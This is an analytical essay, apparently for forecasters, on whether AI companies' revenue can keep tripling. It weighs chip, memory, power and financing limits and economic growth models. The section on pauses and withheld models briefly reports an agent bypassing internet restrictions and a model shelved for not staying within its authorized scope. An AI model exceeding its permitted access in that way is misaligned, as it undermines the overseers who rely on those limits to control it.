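In licensed professions, the law may require a qualified person to approve AI's work, and someone has to accept liability for mistakes. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 to draft a contract and $600 to check an AI's draft. The client will pay at most $400 for the AI, however good the draft is. That limit could rise if insurers or regulators came to trust AI enough to accept a shorter check.

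People also limit output when they must do part of a job. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and a person does the rest, each person can produce at most five times as much. Raising AI's share from 80% to 90% doubles that to ten times. Late gains in capability can therefore be worth more than early ones, which fits the view that better models keep enlarging the market. But until AI can do the remaining tasks, the people who do them are scarce, and much of the gain may go to them as higher pay.

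### A rising ceiling without exponential growth

The moving-ceiling argument is a good reason to doubt that saturation is near. With the illustrative inputs above, if AI could do every task and customers used it for all of them, AI revenue would be $3.6 trillion a year at today's relative price, or 20 times current revenue.

However, the ceiling can keep rising while percentage growth slows. If each year's models add $200 billion of yearly revenue, the market grows from $200 billion to $400 billion, $600 billion and then $800 billion, while its annual growth multiple falls from 2x to 1.5x and then 1.33x. At that pace, revenue doesn't reach $2 trillion until 2035.

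For revenue to keep tripling every year, the industry has to add twice its previous year's revenue each year. At that pace, revenue would reach the limit of 20-fold growth in the example by the spring of 2029. Any further growth would have to come from higher prices relative to human labor, or from work that nobody pays people to do today.

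## Limits of chips, power and finance

Even if customers want three times as much AI every year, AI companies can sell it to them only if they have enough computing power. A forecaster can convert any revenue path into the hardware it needs:

`chips needed = yearly revenue / revenue per chip`

In early 2025, Erdil estimated revenue at about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, roughly unchanged since ChatGPT came out. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3. At $10,000 of revenue per H100-equivalent, $2 trillion a year would take 200 million H100-equivalents and $20 trillion would take 2 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million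 were running.

### Has revenue per chip stayed the same?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the leading developers use, including rented ones. The table shows each company's year-end run rate divided by its chip count.

| Company and date | Chips | Run rate | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 | about $2 billion | $19,000 |
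| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 386,000 | $5.5 billion | $14,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | $21 billion | $12,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.19 million | $9 billion | $7,600 |
| Both, end of 2025 | 2.93 million | $30 billion | $10,200 |

The combined figure for 2025 is almost exactly Erdil's, though the chip counts are rough. OpenAI's could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Revenue per chip probably rose in 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected both companies to have about four times as much computing power by the end of the year. If they were on track in October, together they had about 9.3 million chips and revenue of $14,000 per chip. Anthropic's revenue per chip would have nearly tripled, to about $21,000. These estimates rely on a projected chip count, but according to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue per dollar of computing also roughly tripled in a year.

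Revenue per chip is lower when averaged across all the world's AI chips. Extending recent growth in chip sales gives about 30 million running chips in August 2026, so a generative AI market of $200 billion works out to about $6,700 per chip. Many of those chips are not used for generative AI. Meta, for example, uses a large share of its chips to choose the ads and posts that people see.

| Yearly revenue | Chips at $6,700 each | Chips at $10,000 each | Chips at $14,000 each |
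|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 90 million | 60 million | 43 million |
| $2 trillion | 300 million | 200 million | 143 million |
| $10 trillion | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 714 million |
| $20 trillion | 3 billion | 2 billion | 1.4 billion |

### When tripling revenue would outrun the chips

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. One supply path continues that 2.5x growth. The other uses analysts' forecasts of capital spending by the largest cloud companies. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts these forecasts at $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. According to Epoch AI, a dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, and the second path extends that trend.

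In both cases, revenue starts at $200 billion in August 2026 and triples every year. Chips come into use three months after they are sold, and all the world's AI chips are available for generative AI, a generous assumption. The table shows when this revenue would require more chips than exist.

| Revenue per chip | Chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year | Spending follows analysts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
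| $10,000 | spring 2029, at $3.4 trillion | spring 2028, at $1.2 trillion |
| $14,000 | early 2031, at $25 trillion | late 2028, at $2.3 trillion |
| $20,000 | after revenue passes world output | mid-2029, at about $4.5 trillion |

At Erdil's $10,000, tripling revenue would outgrow supply in 2028 or 2029. The analysts' path may be too pessimistic, because their forecasts have been too low before. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The faster path looks too optimistic after a few years. If a dollar buys only 30% more computing power each year, spending on that path would have to almost double annually, from $777 billion in 2026 to about $5.5 trillion in 2029, or nearly 5% of world GDP.

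OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. They used 15–20% of running AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, sustaining 4x growth would require the industry's spending to more than double each year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. A forecast of $20 trillion in revenue in 2030 may therefore depend on part of the economic transformation happening before revenue reaches that level.

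### Memory and power

High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, now makes up 63% of their component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that only three companies supply the world's memory chips and that, according to the investment bank Jefferies, shortages have given them unprecedented power over prices.

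Memory may still allow revenue to reach $2 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once on the best models. Each agent would have to bring in $12,000 to $61,000 a year for revenue to total $2 trillion, which is comparable to a worker's pay. Reaching $20 trillion with the same memory would require ten times as much per agent.

Power is harder to add quickly. OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts per chip at the end of 2025, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 200 million chips would need about 220 gigawatts, more than 40 times New York City's consumption. But newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. OpenAI's power use per H100-equivalent fell by about 25% a year between 2023 and 2025. If that continues, $2 trillion of revenue in late 2028 would need about 100 gigawatts, assuming $10,000 of revenue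 per chip.

Power supply would then have to grow about 2.25x a year to keep up with tripling revenue. The power capacity of the largest single data center has grown about that fast, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but total capacity would have to grow that fast too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that land alone can't replace a site with a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment. Anthropic's data-center partner Fluidstack works with several developers at once because each already controls some of these scarce sites.

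### How revenue pays for computing power

AI companies can get new data centers before they have the money to pay for them. They promise future payments, lenders advance money against those promises, and the new computing power is supposed to earn the revenue that makes the payments.

Anthropic is expanding with the help of debt backed by Broadcom and Google. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building program. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for Google chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centers. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, the lenders can recover money from the equipment, and the chip company Broadcom covers further losses on most of the debt. Google gives similar support for the data centers. The chip lenders without Broadcom's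 protection are repaid last and charge 8.5% interest, while the largest protected group charges 5.75%.

Whether the loop pays for itself depends mainly on revenue per chip. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. At OpenAI's 2025 power use per chip, the data center would hold about 920,000 H100-equivalents. Repaying $38 billion over five years at 5.75% interest takes $9 billion a year, so each H100-equivalent has to earn about $10,800 a year to cover the loan and running costs. At 8.5% interest, it would have to earn $11,500. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt would raise the requirement at 5.75% to about $13,800, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic seem to earn per chip now and doesn't cover staff. More efficient chips or slower repayment would lower the required revenue.

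Anthropic has now promised far more than $50 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases over about two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals eleven years of revenue at October's run rate. Spread evenly over twenty years, it is $45 billion a year, only slightly more than Anthropic already spends on computing. If most of it falls due in the first ten years, the yearly bill could exceed October's revenue run rate.

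Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term computing, about half its computing bill, is more relevant to a forecast. Anthropic could get more chips quickly this way, but its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan.

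The cloud companies are also running short of their own cash. The four largest buyers, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count after their first-quarter results. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that spending by these four and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations is growing about 23%. Spending was due to overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. A year later, the companies would need outside money for about 28% of their spending.

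Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, since lenders supplied about $50 billion even though Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion. But the lenders relied heavily on Google and Broadcom, which can't guarantee unlimited debt. At $10,000 per chip, reaching $2 trillion in revenue in late 2028 would take about $3 trillion of new data centers, roughly what analysts expect the cloud companies to spend on everything from 2026 to 2028. Reaching $20 trillion in revenue two years later would take about $20 trillion of new data centers.

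### What a revenue miss would do

Long-term commitments make a revenue shortfall much more damaging. For example, an AI company that earns $100 billion and expects to triple that might commit to $150 billion of computing for the following year. If revenue only doubles, to $200 billion, the company has $50 billion left for everything else instead of the expected $150 billion, so a one-third shortfall in revenue cuts the remaining money by two-thirds.

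The company would probably drop its short-term rentals first, then delay new leases. Cloud companies would have unused capacity, and lenders would charge more for the next project or refuse to finance it. In a default, losses could reach Google and Broadcom, which would also lose chip sales. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade, and warned that the investments tied to OpenAI depend on revenue arriving fast enough to cover the debt.

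The effect on computing power would come later. Data centers under construction would still open, and installed chips would keep working. Even if chip sales stayed at their estimated 2026 level, the world's stock of chips would grow by about 60% in the first year and almost 40% in the second. A cancelled data center would reduce revenue only after its planned opening date, perhaps when demand had recovered. Anthropic could also withstand a revenue shortfall for some time, because it had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September.

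### Pauses and withheld models

AI companies can also deliberately slow their own revenue growth. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more training in September after an agent bypassed internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

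The lack of a new model may help explain why OpenAI's run rate was flat in October and November, though no published evidence separates its effect from that of competition or saturation. Anthropic could face similar limits. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress, which could trigger extra safety rules.

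Short pauses barely affect a long forecast. If revenue grows at 2x a year instead of 3x for three months and then recovers to 3x, the forecast date moves by about a month. If growth drops to 1.5x for a year, the delay is nearly eight months. OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training in 2025, so a training pause could free chips to serve customers, if the company had models it was willing to sell. The greater risk is that a forecaster mistakes a pause for a ceiling on demand and projects the slower growth for years.

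### Could each chip earn more?

Higher revenue per chip would loosen all these limits. If the stock of chips grows 2.5x a year, revenue can triple each year if revenue per chip rises 20% a year. If spending follows the analysts' path, revenue per chip would have to rise about 64% in 2028 and 91% in 2029 for revenue to keep tripling.

There are good reasons to expect revenue per chip to rise somewhat. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4x a year, while demand for tokens grows roughly 10x. It predicts that the largest models will become more expensive and everyday users will switch to smaller ones. By May 2026, chip rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Chips are also improving faster at running agents than their H100-equivalents suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity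 for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing power grew 2.6x. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, which works out at about $55,000 per chip, although this may count only the chips that serve customers.

Higher rental prices for computing raise AI companies' costs, and they raise revenue only if customers also pay more. In the third quarter Anthropic cut its prices instead, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to about $1.73. The drop was partly due to expensive short-term rentals. OpenAI's revenue per chip fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, even though its models improved greatly.

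Revenue of $14,000–20,000 per chip seems plausible for the next two years, and would be enough for total revenue to reach $2 trillion in late 2028 on either supply path. Reaching $20 trillion in late 2030 on the analysts' path would require about $50,000 of revenue from every AI chip in the world, including those now used to choose ads.

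## What economic models say about the same years

If AI revenue triples every year for three more years, it will rise from $200 billion to $5.4 trillion a year by August 2029. Customers could pay for that out of extra output that AI makes possible, or out of money they now spend on other things, mainly wages. Revenue figures don't show how much comes from each, so forecasters use models of the whole economy to estimate what a revenue path implies for GDP, wages and jobs.

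### What $5.4 trillion would do to GDP

The table shows five ways the extra $5.2 trillion could affect world output, as a percentage of today's $118 trillion. The last two rows assume that AI costs half as much as the people it replaces, so it takes over work that employers now pay $10.4 trillion for, about 15% of the world's wages.

| Source of the extra revenue | Added output over three years | Added output in the third year |
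|---|---|---|
| New output, all of it captured by AI companies | 4% | 3% |
| New output, 30% captured | 15% | 10% |
| New output, 10% captured | 44% | 31% |
| Wages, and the displaced workers stay idle | 0% | 0% |
| Wages, and they all find equally productive jobs | 9% | 6% |

AI revenue can rise with zero gain in total output. Suppose a law firm replaces a clerk who costs $100 with AI that costs $50. The AI company gains $50 of revenue and the firm or its clients save the other $50, but the same amount of legal work gets done. Total output rises only when the clerk starts producing something else.

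So the same revenue curve is compatible with no extra growth and with growth of about 27% in the third year. The 31% in the table is a share of today's output, and output would already be larger by then. Only the row with 10% capture reaches the 20–30% growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, and only in the third year.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The most detailed recent model comes from Anthropic, and forecasters are extrapolating the same company's revenue. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. They call their three scenarios "not predictions" and give no probabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see AI's economic effects, though the paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's.

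The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. AI either does a task outright or helps a worker do it faster, and to a first approximation:

productivity gain = 60% × share of tasks AI can do × share of those it is used for × gain on each task

The 60% is workers' share of national income. In the middle scenario, the calculation is 60% × 30% × 40% × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the logarithmic gain, equivalent to a 36% fall in cost. GDP rises by more than 3% because automated tasks need machines and investors build more of them.

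In the model, only cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) are exposed to AI. They account for 62% of employment. As AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer of these workers, and pay falls too slowly to prevent layoffs. The people laid off then look for other kinds of work, which takes time because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Unemployment rises as long as cognitive jobs disappear faster than other employers hire.

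| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

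In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all tasks, or nearly half of today's cognitive work. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and almost all of the gain goes to the owners of capital.

These results depend mostly on what the economists assumed about AI. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of the economy's tasks and was used for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. To reach 30% of all tasks by 2030, use would have to grow about 2.4x a year. The model shows what would follow from that growth but doesn't predict whether it will happen.

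The model also leaves out factors that could raise or lower its results. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that GDP in the model depends only on what the economy can produce. If millions of people lost their jobs, they would spend less, and GDP could fall short of the model's projection. This omission is serious in the extreme scenario, where unemployment is higher than it was after the 2008 financial crisis.

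However, AI barely speeds up research in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. New ideas don't improve AI itself, so the model excludes the feedback on which the AI Futures Project bases its short timelines. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate this effect, while some thought the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment.

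### Which revenue path fits each scenario

Korinek and colleagues don't estimate AI revenue, but their equations imply a rough figure. In their model, an employer who automates a task pays for the capital that does it, and that payment is the closest thing to AI revenue.

In the extreme scenario AI automates 27% of tasks and merely assists with another 3%. The cost of an automated task falls by about half, but its share of total spending falls by only 28%, because buyers want more of the work when it gets cheaper. Spending on automated tasks is therefore:

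60% × 27% × 0.72 ≈ 11.7% of GDP

Anthropic puts US GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, so the spending comes to $5.2 trillion a year. The last column of the table gives the growth multiple needed for US revenue to reach that level from August 2026, assuming Americans account for half of the $200 billion generative AI market.

| Scenario | Tasks automated | Spending on them, share of US GDP | Spending per year | Growth multiple |
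|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2% | 1.0% | $0.35 trillion | 1.5x |
| Substantial | 9% | 4.4% | $1.6 trillion | 2.3x |
| Extreme | 27% | 11.7% | $5.2 trillion | 3.2x |

The same calculation gives $110–190 billion for mid-2026, compared with actual US revenue of about $100 billion, so its estimates may be somewhat high. It also leaves out what employers pay for AI that only assists workers, and treats all the capital that does automated work as if AI companies supplied it.

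Steady tripling would bring US revenue to about $4.1 trillion at the start of 2030, much closer to the extreme scenario than to the substantial one. Anyone who projects tripling that far should therefore expect something like double-digit unemployment and falling pay for office workers, or explain why AI companies could earn so much without these effects. If growth slows by 10–30% per doubling, US revenue reaches $0.8–1.9 trillion, a range that includes the substantial scenario.

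Today's calm labor market is consistent with all of these scenarios, because they diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast capability and adoption are rising, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than people think. If he is right, revenue should slow before capability does.

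### Why other economists expect so little

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft survey by Cunningham (2025), collects fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who used essentially the same formula as the Anthropic Institute but with smaller inputs.

| Estimate | Tasks AI can do | Share it is used for | Saving on each task | Total productivity gain |
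|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Modest, by 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial, by 2030 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Extreme, by 2030 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |

Each input in the extreme row is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but together they make the total almost 20 times as large. Acemoglu thinks even 0.7% may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

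The other low estimates that Cunningham lists make similar assumptions:

- **An IMF paper on Europe** has AI exposure of about 20%, adoption of 23% and savings of 27%. It finds a gain of around 1% over five years, and warns that regulation could cut this by more than 30%.
- **A paper for the European Central Bank** applies Acemoglu's method to the euro area and gets about 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years.
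- **The OECD's 2024 paper** assumes savings of 30% per task and finds that AI adds 0.25–0.6 points a year to US productivity growth. Its authors also allow for industries that AI barely improves becoming a larger part of the economy.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates share an input. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, both took the 23% from the same 2024 study, and the IMF paper uses the same figure. An error in it would shift all three estimates in the same direction. Some inputs are also going out of date quickly. Fewer than 5% of US firms used AI when the OECD economists wrote in 2024. By autumn 2026 about 25% did, though the Census Bureau had broadened its survey question in between.

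AI revenue could be high even if economic growth is low, however. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI does 4.6% of tasks and saves 27% of their labor cost. If AI companies received the remaining 73%, they would earn about 2% of US GDP, or roughly $600 billion a year. US AI revenue could reach that level by 2034 if it grew only 1.3x a year, but if it grew 3x a year, it would reach it in spring 2028. Reaching it that early would almost certainly mean that at least one of Acemoglu's inputs was too low.

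### How unautomated tasks hold back output

Economists who expect modest growth often argue that the tasks AI can't do will become bottlenecks. A simple production function shows how this works:

`output = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/H)`

Here `s` is the share of tasks that AI does, `A` is the amount of work AI does on each of them, and `H` is the amount of work people do on each remaining task. `A` and `H` both start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use.

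| Share of tasks AI does | AI does 10 times as much | AI does an unlimited amount | Unlimited, and people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 4x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 10x | 100x |

When AI does 30% of tasks, making AI vastly more productive barely raises output, because the remaining 70% limit it. Output can double only if the workers AI has replaced move to those remaining tasks, so retraining and job searches matter a great deal for growth.

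Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but growth can still be fast before output reaches that limit. If AI went from doing no tasks to doing 30% of them in four years, and everyone it displaced found other work, output could double in that time, growing about 19% a year. Growth would then stop until AI could do more tasks.

Korinek notes in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land, raw materials and perhaps energy could become relatively more valuable even after full automation, because people can't make more of them the way they can make more computers and robots.

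### GATE and the reinvestment loop

Epoch AI's GATE model also has bottlenecks, but growth on its default path reaches about 30% a year. The difference comes mainly from investment. *GATE* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which spending on AI buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation makes the economy richer, so it can spend still more on AI. The number of AI workers can therefore grow much faster than the human population.

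*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default simulations, world economic growth may pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate 50–70% of tasks. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute's model, so weaker bottlenecks explain little of the gap between the two models. In GATE, AI can automate every kind of task, including physical work, and a planner invests whatever amount is best for households in the long run.

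For 2025 that amount was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. The four largest buyers of AI computing planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they concede that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Errors in the model seem more likely to explain most of the thirtyfold difference, since investors can't count on collecting the value of automation that hasn't happened yet.

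AI companies' revenue is also evidence against the model's default dates. The model predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which its developers consider extremely unlikely. That growth would require AI to add roughly $24 trillion of output in a year. Even if AI companies captured only 10% of that, their revenue would have to grow about 13-fold from $200 billion.

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in GATE by adding uncertain returns for investors, benefits that AI developers can't capture, and workers who never switch tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Critics say GATE leaves out slow adoption, the difficulty of building robots, and market power. Others say its growth projections are too low because AI can't rapidly improve its own software in the model.

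Erdil, who led the work on GATE, doesn't predict that the economy will follow its default path. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he does not "personally predict" average US growth of 30% a year over the next ten years. He said the model gives that result with some reasonable inputs, but his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong. GATE is therefore better evidence that reinvestment could produce explosive growth than evidence about when it will.

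### A $250 billion economy that GDP hardly shows

Official statistics may be slow to reveal which model is right. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the US "AI economy" was worth about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. They treat AI as if it were an island that buys electricity and labor from the rest of the country and sells its services back:

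$110 billion of training + $164 billion of AI services − $23 billion of power and labor ≈ $251 billion

To get these figures, they estimated how much electricity AI data centers used, converted it into hours of chip time, and priced those hours at rental rates. They also made the rough assumptions that half the computing went to training and that AI services sold for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them.

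The $250 billion is hard to find in GDP because it is spread across cloud computing, software and other industries. Other businesses also buy much of it as an input, so it appears only as part of the value of what they sell. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) notes that money spent on AI is already part of GDP. Improvements in quality are harder to count.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI services of a given quality falls 94% a year. The AI economy they measure therefore grew about 27-fold in 2025 after adjusting for quality, but only about 2.4-fold in dollars. If the whole improvement had passed into final goods and services, real US GDP growth would have been four percentage points higher that year. They call this an upper bound. A benchmark score can improve greatly without making a customer's business much more productive. Korinek and McKelvey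 don't claim that today's mismeasurement materially changes the headline figures.

Goldman Sachs reached a smaller figure by another method. *AI has added $160 billion to ‘true GDP’ since 2022* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the bank's estimate does not appear in the official data either.

The gap could close suddenly. As long as AI companies compete mainly with last year's models, falling prices hide most of the growth in what AI produces. Korinek and McKelvey expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, its price will depend more on wages and may fall more slowly. Growth in AI capacity would then show up in both revenue and GDP.

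Revenue is still a better starting point for an extrapolation than the $250 billion, which includes free use, training that no customer paid for, and presumably chips used to choose ads and posts. OpenAI and Anthropic together had less than $18 billion in revenue in 2025.
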